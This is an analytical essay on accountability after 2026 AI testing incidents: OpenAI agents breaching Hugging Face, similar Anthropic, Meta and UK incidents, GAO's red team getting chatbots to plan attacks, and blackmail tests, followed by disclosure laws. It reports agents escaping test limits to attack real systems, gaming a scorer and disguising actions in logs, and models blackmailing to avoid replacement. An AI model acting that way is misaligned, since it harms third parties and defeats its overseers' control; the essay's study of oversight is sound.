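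Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

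In that announcement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention the warnings from May, June or early July. It called its findings preliminary, and its staff described the earlier activity at a security conference in August. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page one. Axios (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

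### What the opened logs answered

The logs were enough to fully answer one of the five accountability questions, what happened in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts suggested that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the test's solutions.

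OpenAI had foreseen this harm, since it lists unauthorised internet activity among the risks its barriers were meant to control. In its description of the test environment, it explains how the barriers worked, but not whether anyone had tried to break them before the tests began.

The reports are less clear about who knew. An internal team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but OpenAI states that the leaders handling the July response were unaware of it or of its significance. OpenAI names none of these people. In a California lawsuit, punitive damages could depend on whether anyone senior knew and approved, and a plaintiff would have to find that out because the published account doesn't include it.

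OpenAI describes in some detail what it changed. Its repairs in early July failed within days, and the resumed tests in effect served as the check on those repairs. After 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the research model. It also built a new test of how often models attack infrastructure, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the harm happened in a setting where OpenAI had deliberately left those protections out.

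OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But it cites no rule for when on-call staff must stop a test, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision on 27 June broke one.

The independent investigators could not fill these gaps. OpenAI set the period they examined, and the seven questions the two sides agreed on did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say it removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, and that they marked every other important redaction. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more access than first planned, extending their time on its premises from two days to six.

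Cotra, one of the three, argues that publishing detailed evidence lets outsiders judge the investigators too, and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Her team's report documents the agents' behaviour well, but readers still have only OpenAI's word about managers' decisions. METR had proposed a broader kind of inquiry, which could take months. According to The Decoder, it would trace the causes in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work.

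The logs also had an unusual weakness, because the system under test was trying to rewrite them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

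### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. It had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed Claude's access.

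On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in its own tests, some of which deliberately allowed internet access. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real software developers. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to recover accounts using access tokens another agent had left behind. The institute said it found no harm and had notified those affected. It also changed its testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

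The same day, OpenAI acknowledged another incident, in which one of its models attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. Meta followed on 5 August. Unnamed sources quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems.

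| Models | Who ran the test | Who noticed | When it became public | Where the blame went | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, against Hugging Face | OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July | OpenAI admitted it on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended | OpenAI | Long reports from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood; Hugging Face's own account |
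| Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic, in a later review | 30 July, at least three months after the earliest incident | A "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular | A detailed post on all three incidents |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's test | Irregular | Irregular, according to OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular | Posts by both companies |
| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | 5 August | Irregular | A statement from Meta and a general post by Irregular |
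| Anthropic and OpenAI, in UK tests | The UK institute | The UK institute | 4 August | Mainly the institute's own test rules | A technical report with the models, number of incidents and detection times |

Organisations that had run the tests themselves gave the fullest accounts of what had gone wrong. Where a contractor was involved, the developer could say less, or could blame the contractor.

### Irregular and its customers

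Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic was more generous to Irregular, listing precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand. It said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a company as the target for one test without realising that a little-known website used the same name. Irregular said it had also unintentionally given the test environment internet access. In a few runs, models attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the clash of names and described the cases its customers had disclosed as one underlying issue.

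The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular's account gives no total number of incidents and examines only one of Anthropic's three. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the publication that nothing in it "is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular also declined to say whether other customers had been affected. The criticism went too far on one point, because Irregular did state that the affected parties had been notified, though not when or by whom.

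The accounts are also hard to reconcile. Irregular says its instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find the target. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look and stated that Claude had no internet access. Both could be true, but an outsider would need the complete instructions to judge whether the model ignored them or nobody set a clear boundary.

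Computer security teams set that boundary in their rules of engagement. Irregular now promises a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers, which suggests that the old one wasn't good enough. It also says a typical job involves thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. That leaves little time to check anything by hand, and the developers who buy the tests presumably have some influence over the schedule.

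Irregular argues that the attacks were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, among logs full of legitimate hacking. Anthropic's figures support part of this. Its six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of them. But Anthropic had held some of the incident transcripts since April, and once it searched for signs of internet access, it found all three incidents within two days.

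Under American law, neither company can escape liability simply by blaming the other. A business is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it remains liable for its own, and courts make exceptions for unusually dangerous work. A victim could argue that running a capable hacking model without its normal safeguards is that kind of work. The victim could sue both companies and leave them to dispute their shares. The contract between developer and contractor may determine those shares, but it can't take away the rights of a victim who didn't sign it.

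At least one politician rejected the contractor defence. In a 7 August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

### Whether anyone had to force the companies

These incidents suggest that responsibility can be assigned without common standards. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, although no industry standard required it to. A standard was hardly necessary because breaking into a stranger's computers is clearly wrong, and the logs linked particular agents to a particular victim. The painkiller case is harder because people can reasonably disagree about how many dangerous answers a developer may tolerate.

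A less flattering explanation is that companies took responsibility only when others forced them to. Hugging Face had already gone public and held the evidence that confirmed the link to OpenAI. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's admission. Meta confirmed an incident that sources had described to a reporter.

Anthropic is the best counterexample, because the victims it reached knew nothing and it could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might also have led it to the truth without Hugging Face. Outside pressure therefore better explains when companies looked than what they did with the results. It also affects which cases the public knows about. An incident would go uncounted if the company never searched its logs and the victim never noticed.

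Taking responsibility in a blog post also brings no outside sanction. OpenAI suffered a real setback when it stopped work on its research model, but that was its own decision. When The Record asked in August whether police had contacted Irregular or its three customers, or whether victims were considering legal action, none of the companies answered. The FTC's inquiry could still lead to a penalty.

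### The product-recall comparison

Some experts think punishment would make matters worse. Buie-Moltz, in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, collected views at the University of Virginia's business school while Congress was considering new AI safety bills. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy there, wants policy to encourage fast disclosure above all. He fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings penalties or a shutdown.

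Anthropic's case shows why this is a reasonable worry. A company that finds an old break-in its victims haven't noticed has more reason to stay silent if telling them is sure to bring a fine, and the victims may then go on using passwords they don't know were stolen. The argument applies less to the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim had already called in law enforcement and OpenAI would have risked exposure by staying silent.

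Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, compares the problem to product recalls. A manufacturer often learns of a defect before customers or regulators can see it, so companies need incentives to report defects and must face credible consequences if they fail to act. The comparison is imperfect, as the article acknowledges, because a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently with new instructions or in a new setting.

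Car recalls also support leniency less than Laseter's argument might suggest. American carmakers must tell the regulator about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, and can be fined for reporting late. Announcing a recall doesn't protect them from lawsuits by people the defect has injured. A similar approach to AI testing would penalise concealment and delay but not prompt reporting, and victims could still claim compensation.

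It is difficult to decide when a disclosure deadline should start. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying the incidents, which is fast by the carmakers' rule, but by then the earliest break-in was about three months old. If the deadline runs only from discovery, a company that never reads its logs won't miss it. A disclosure rule would therefore also need to require companies to review the logs of dangerous tests during the tests or soon afterwards.

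## Whether publishing test results reduces political blame

Gillespie and colleagues expect secrecy about testing to bring political blame, which implies that whoever runs the tests could avoid some of that blame by publishing the results. The cases of content moderation and Gemini's images gave mixed evidence for this, and neither involved a published red-team report. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a nonpartisan agency that investigates for the US Congress, published a red-team report. Its investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a terrorist attack, and all four eventually helped.

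### Four chatbots and two attacks

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, GAO tested the four most widely used chatbots once each, without telling their developers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO assigned the scenarios at random. It gave two chatbots a bombing scenario meant to cause mass casualties and the other two an electrical grid attack meant to cause economic harm.

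GAO's account of the tests, *Artificial Intelligence*, states that the prompts triggered safeguards every time. The chatbots refused requests, or their developers' systems removed information or suspended accounts. Investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

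GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts included a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO called the plans "largely viable", but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. GAO was judging whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

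Investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience, so a reader needs to know how much each contributed.

### What GAO left out

GAO withheld the prompts, the techniques for getting round safeguards and the name of the chatbot behind each plan, which it replaced with a letter from A to D. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, attributes the missing prompts and attack "recipes" to safety. That is a good reason, since GAO had just shown that the prompts worked on products anyone could use. The same reason covers some of the other items in a testing record, but not all of them:

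| Item | What GAO made public | Does safety justify withholding the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and techniques | That the techniques were common ones | Yes |
| Harmful answers | The type of attack, and whether the chatbot suggested a place, time and method | Yes |
| Which chatbot produced which plan | Four names and four letters, unmatched | Partly, because a match could show an attacker which product suits which attack |
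| Model version | The season of the tests; ABC News reports that GAO redacted model information | Hardly, once the developer has replaced that version |
| Tests and time | One test per chatbot, each under 12 hours | No |
| Scoring rule | Whether the information could help an attacker, with experts checking the plans | Only for technical details |
| What came from the chatbot and what from investigators | That investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, with more in the methodology | Not for a breakdown by topic |
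| Fixes and retests | The developers' own statements | Perhaps for details of a fix, but not for a retest result |

Fairness is a better argument than safety for hiding which chatbot produced which plan. If GAO had named them, people would have ranked the companies on one test each, in different scenarios. But hiding the names also meant that no company could be held responsible for a particular plan, and that all four shared the blame for the worst of them.

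The developers could learn more than the public. GAO shared its findings with them on request, according to ABC News, and OpenAI reviewed 325 of the responses. In October, Anthropic still wanted more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

Like anyone who tests a product from outside, GAO couldn't show whether the developers already knew about these weaknesses or what they had changed before release.

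### The developers' objections

Anthropic argued that GAO had not measured uplift, because it had no baseline, such as a second team planning the same attack with an ordinary search engine. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope.

That answer is hard to reconcile with the statement in GAO's own summary that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO timed only one side of that comparison. The full report was a little more careful. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, GAO wrote that the plans "could have taken weeks or months" without AI. It also conceded that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. The tests don't establish the estimate, though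 it may well be right, because collecting scattered information takes time.

GAO accepted some of Anthropic's other points, agreeing that the tests captured one moment, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between chatbots. One success in one test is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. Even that rate would be worrying for a harm this serious, because an attacker can try again.

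OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had, in the end, provided information that someone could use in an attack. OpenAI also stressed how often ChatGPT had refused or offered something safer. OpenAI judged that three responses fell short of its policies. If those were the only failures among the 325 it reviewed, ChatGPT failed less than 1 per cent of the time, yet the investigators still achieved their goal. OpenAI's and GAO's descriptions of the test are both accurate. According to FedScoop, Walsh said that one company had made a similar argument about more than 300 prompts, and that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that his team "got the nefarious information that we were after".

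All four companies replied that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI offered some evidence: it replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives, and that it refused the requests behind the three bad responses. GAO's report includes no outside verification of these results. The replay also shows only that the old attack no longer works, so GAO would have to try new attacks on Astra to find out whether it was harder to misuse.

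SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, argued that GAO had used paid US accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. This helps explain the result, but it is a weak defence unless terrorists are unlikely to pay for a subscription.

Almost any independent test will draw the objection that it covered old versions. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and developers release models much faster than that. If upgrading a model fully answered the findings, a careful outside investigation could never count against a developer.

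### How Hassan used the findings

GAO made no recommendations, but Hassan did. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. On the day GAO released the report, she announced that one of the committee's first hearings would be about AI. "The AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical," she said. She added that a terrorist could log on to a chatbot and leave within 12 hours with "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack.

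Six days later, in an NHPR interview (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026), she called for a ban on releasing new models until companies prove that their safeguards would stop people from using the models to plan violence. She also wants companies to tell law enforcement about dangerous attempts to manipulate their products.

Hassan's summary goes further than the evidence. The investigators supplied some of the knowledge themselves, so a less skilled terrorist might have taken longer or given up, while a skilled one might have managed without a chatbot. Readers can make this criticism because GAO published the limits of its test along with the results. If Hassan had described a confidential briefing, readers would have had to take her word for it or dismiss it.

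It would be unfair to call this politicised blame, because Hassan criticised the whole industry rather than a company whose politics she dislikes, and the concern isn't confined to her party. In March the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had published a separate request to GAO from August Pfluger, a Republican, about how AI had changed extremists' ability to carry out attacks. But the report did give Hassan a much stronger argument for the bill she was promoting.

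News coverage was less careful than the report. The Hindustan Times headline *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* implies that the tests had a pass mark, but there was no agreed standard. The article dates the tests to May, while ABC News gives April. FedScoop describes both plans to attack the grid as drone attacks, but one used firearms. These discrepancies are small. GAO's summary is enough to correct the one about drones but not the one about dates, because it places the tests only in spring 2026. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) compared 11 outlets and found that they differed in how many of GAO's caveats they reported. AI models produced the comparison, so it is only rough evidence.

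### A test that named the chatbots

An earlier test of the same danger took the opposite approach to names. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings.

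The group published results for each product, which ASIS International summarises. Perplexity assisted in 100 per cent of responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the supposed attacker in 76 per cent of its responses. The rates depend on how the group chose its scenarios and judged the answers, but publishing them earned Anthropic some credit and left Perplexity facing a specific accusation.

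GAO's report listed Claude and three rival chatbots as having helped to plan an attack. The two findings are compatible, because a model can refuse most teenagers who ask about violence and still help investigators who spend hours working around its safeguards. A company that had invested in resisting such sustained attempts would get no credit in GAO's format, even if its product had held out much longer than the others.

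### The exercise the government didn't publish

In October 2024 the US standards agency NIST and the testing organisation Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise at a computer security conference in Virginia. Over two days, dozens of researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also tried NIST's guidance for testing AI and found some of its risk categories too poorly defined to use.

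NIST never published the report on the exercise. Wired revealed this in August 2025, citing people who said NIST had held back several AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One unnamed source compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and cigarettes.

This case fits the argument of Gillespie and colleagues better than the GAO report does. Because NIST withheld the findings, people who knew about them suspected a political motive. Their suspicion fell on the government rather than on the companies whose systems had shown flaws. Those companies benefited from the secrecy. Hardly anyone knew what the flaws were, so few people asked what Meta had done about them.

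The claim that NIST withheld the report for political reasons rests mainly on unnamed sources, and agencies also delay reports for routine reasons. NIST could have weakened the accusation by publishing the report late or by explaining why it didn't publish. Even if some of the 139 findings needed to stay private, publishing the methods and the complaints about NIST's guidance would have endangered nobody.

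### When rivals test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of an unusual exchange in which each company tested the other's models. They disclosed that both had relaxed some of the safeguards normally used with a model so that these wouldn't interrupt the tests, and both warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would give detailed help with a bomb attack on a sports venue. The Guardian led with this finding, but also told readers that the tests did not directly reflect how the models behave in public use, where extra filters apply. A Greek account based on the Guardian's article, Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking*, repeats the details about venues and explosives but leaves out the caveat about filters. It does include OpenAI's reply that GPT-5, released after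 the tests, was much better at resisting such requests.

The Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva asks in the headline of *יועץ החדש לטרוריסטים?* whether ChatGPT is terrorists' new adviser. The article also leaves out the conditions and calls Claude a ChatGPT model. Anthropic had reported that North Korean agents were using Claude to fake job applications, so the error linked OpenAI's brand to a rival's problem.

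The Greek and Hebrew articles show how publishing a test's conditions can fail to protect a company. Anyone who looked for the original posts could find the conditions, but a reader of either article had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Two articles can't show how most of the press handled the story.

Releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April didn't protect OpenAI either. Much of the public first heard about this weakness through a competitor's test. A card would not have prevented the headlines, but it might have let OpenAI point to a finding it had already disclosed and explained.

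### The charge of fear-mongering

Anthropic has drawn criticism for test results it published about its own models. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test set in a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options. The blackmail result became international news.

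A month later Anthropic published similar tests on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 per cent. Claude was therefore not unusual, and had become the famous case because Anthropic had run the test and published the result first. This is the clearest sign of a penalty for disclosure among the cases here.

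The accusations of fear-mongering came later and had several causes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend the rules to suit itself. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark rather than to a test. In November, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would destroy open models.

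Sacks and LeCun's suspicion has some basis. An alarming result can make a model seem powerful, and it strengthens the case for regulation that Anthropic has asked for and that might burden smaller rivals more. A company can gain from publishing bad news about itself, so publishing it doesn't by itself prove good faith. But both men had commercial or political positions of their own, and neither accusation shows that a particular result was wrong.

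Publishing test results helps answer the charge that such studies are dubious. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail tests, so a sceptic can run them, change the fictional emails and see whether the behaviour persists. If it disappears when the model has a reasonable alternative, the original headline was misleading. Nobody can tell from a log or scoring rule whether Anthropic published out of concern for the public or for its own advantage, and its critics would probably keep disagreeing about that.

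A company's disclosures can also be cited later in a different argument. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Two months later, ABC News mentioned this in its article on the GAO report, as background on the dangers of AI. Journalists can't use a rival's incidents this way if the rival never reports them.

### What silence costs

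A company that discovers an alarming result has to weigh the trouble of publishing it against the risk that somebody else will. Suppose that publishing costs the company an amount D in hostile coverage and political attention. Hiding the result costs nothing unless it comes out, in which case the cost is S, and the chance of that is q. If the company cares only about blame, it should publish when

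D < q × S

If a test result would do five times as much damage when discovered as when published, the company is better off publishing only if the chance of discovery is above one in five. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the formula leaves out customers who reward candour and engineers who want outside help. But it shows how secrecy could still be the safer choice for a cautious company, even though a hidden result brings more blame if it is discovered.

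Outsiders were unlikely to discover the blackmail result. They would have had to invent the same scenario and run it on Claude, and even then could not have known what Anthropic had found before release. The weaknesses GAO exploited were easier to discover, because the investigators needed only accounts and common techniques. Outside testing therefore gives developers more reason to be candid, provided that the testers name the companies. A developer that expects to be identified only by a letter has less to fear from the findings.

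The cases give weak support for any general rule about blame. There are only a handful, and they are known because they made news. They leave out companies that published dull or worrying results and met no hostility, and companies that successfully hid a result. Nobody has measured the blame consistently, and the companies differ in many ways besides how much they publish. Sacks might have attacked Anthropic over its support for regulation even if it had never released a system card.

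The cases make it hard to believe that publishing reliably prevents blame. Publishing let readers check Hassan's claim and LeCun's, but it also provided the findings behind several unflattering headlines. A stronger test would compare developers that found similar problems but disclosed different amounts, and count the hostile stories, subpoenas and lawsuits that followed. Researchers can't do this while some developers keep their findings private. If every large developer had to publish the same items, Anthropic would no longer stand out for publishing them, and researchers could see whether total blame fell or merely spread to its rivals.

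## Whether written standards and disclosure laws can close the gap

Several governments now require, or will soon require, large developers to publish information about their safety tests. How much this helps an injured person depends on what the rules ask for, because "standard" can mean four different things: a definition of what counts as red teaming, a test method that sets out how to do it, a reporting template that lists what testers should write down, or a pass mark that a model must reach before release.

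In the painkiller case, a definition of red teaming would settle whether the pharmacists' 400 prepared questions qualified. A standard method might have included trying brand names. A reporting template would have required the developer to list the four dangerous answers left after the retest. But the woman's lawyer would need a pass mark to argue that four was too many.

### What the standards bodies have written

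No existing document does all four jobs. The table places the main ones under the job each does best.

| Kind of standard | Closest document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | NIST's guidance on generative AI | Final since July 2024; voluntary |
| Test method | ISO/IEC 42119-7, on red teaming | In preparation since April 2025 |
| Reporting template | STREAM, for chemical and biological tests | Published in August 2025; voluntary |
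| Pass mark | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use since August 2025; voluntary, but tied to a binding law |

NIST's guidance is worded loosely, like President Biden's 2023 order, and remained in place after the order ended. It distinguishes red teaming by the public, by experts, by a mix of the two, and by people working with AI. A developer who used these terms would at least tell readers who did the testing, but the guidance sets no minimum level of effort.

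The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing guidance on red teaming. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, says the guidance will cover how to plan, run, document and report red-teaming exercises for any type of AI system. In August 2026, the entry of the same title from DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. ISO is also drafting a document on the quality of text-generating systems that builds on this unfinished guidance.

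Work on certificates has moved faster. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) is a draft on how to design certification schemes for AI systems, and was open for public comment until November. Organisations could therefore agree on how to design a certificate before they agree on a method for one of the tests it relies on.

STREAM is the most specific of the four. McCaslin and colleagues published it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. It includes a three-page template for reporting what threat a test represents, how the testers scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same tasks. The template also covers what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, which makes it harder to choose a limit after seeing the score. STREAM so far covers only chemical and biological tests,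 mainly benchmarks, but most of its questions would suit the pharmacists' work too.

The EU code comes closest to a pass mark. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds it. Each company chooses its own level, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same result. But they must also give the regulator the framework that sets out these levels. An investigator could then check whether a company set its limit before the test, which was impossible in the painkiller case.

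### What the laws require

The table compares the main laws and proposals. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

| Measure | What the developer must test | Who sees the result | What it may withhold from the public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks, partly through adversarial testing | The regulator; the public may get a summary | Trade secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
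| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, as its own framework describes | The public, in summary | Trade secrets and security details, with a reason | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The public, in summary | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public, in summary; state officials also get the audit | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million |
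| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Whoever pays for a voluntary audit | The findings, since neither law makes a developer publish them | None for going without an audit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Catastrophic risks, with outside audits | The public, with redactions; federal officials see more | Trade secrets and security details, with a reason | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | Nothing enforceable | Auditors the companies choose | Anything | None |

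Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools" and document their adversarial testing. No finished protocol exists for red teaming, so developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with Article 55.

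Signatories must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model. The report explains how they ran and scored their evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random sampling keeps the company from picking its most flattering examples. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines.

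California's SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new model. A delay like the one with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card could now break the law.

The bill New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the amended law instead follows California's template. That template has no such requirement. The dropped requirement would probably have improved testing records more than anything now in force in the United States.

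Illinois added audits that check whether a developer complied with its obligations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company could therefore pass with a weak framework that it followed faithfully. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which makes them sound broader than they are. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an injured person can't sue under it. Companies must keep the unredacted audit for as long as they offer the model and for five years after that, according to a local news report, Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026).

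Two newer California laws regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to use them. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed both in September 2026, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on independence. The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to decide how it will recognise expert auditors. These auditors must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in any particular model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

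The White House Accord, which six technology executives signed with President Trump in September, is weaker still. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An executive order Trump signed in June had already set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes. A company could take part in both and still publish nothing about its tests.

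### The federal bill

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. One that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need a federally licensed auditor to judge, at least every six months, whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

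The licensed auditor would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have 14 days to reply with a plan to fix any problems, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge the plan. The public would get a redacted version of the report. If federal or state officials thought the company had removed too much, they could ask the department to review the redactions. But the bill exempts the full reports from freedom of information requests, so journalists and injured people could not get them that way.

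The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and its definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so California's law would have required OpenAI to report it only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

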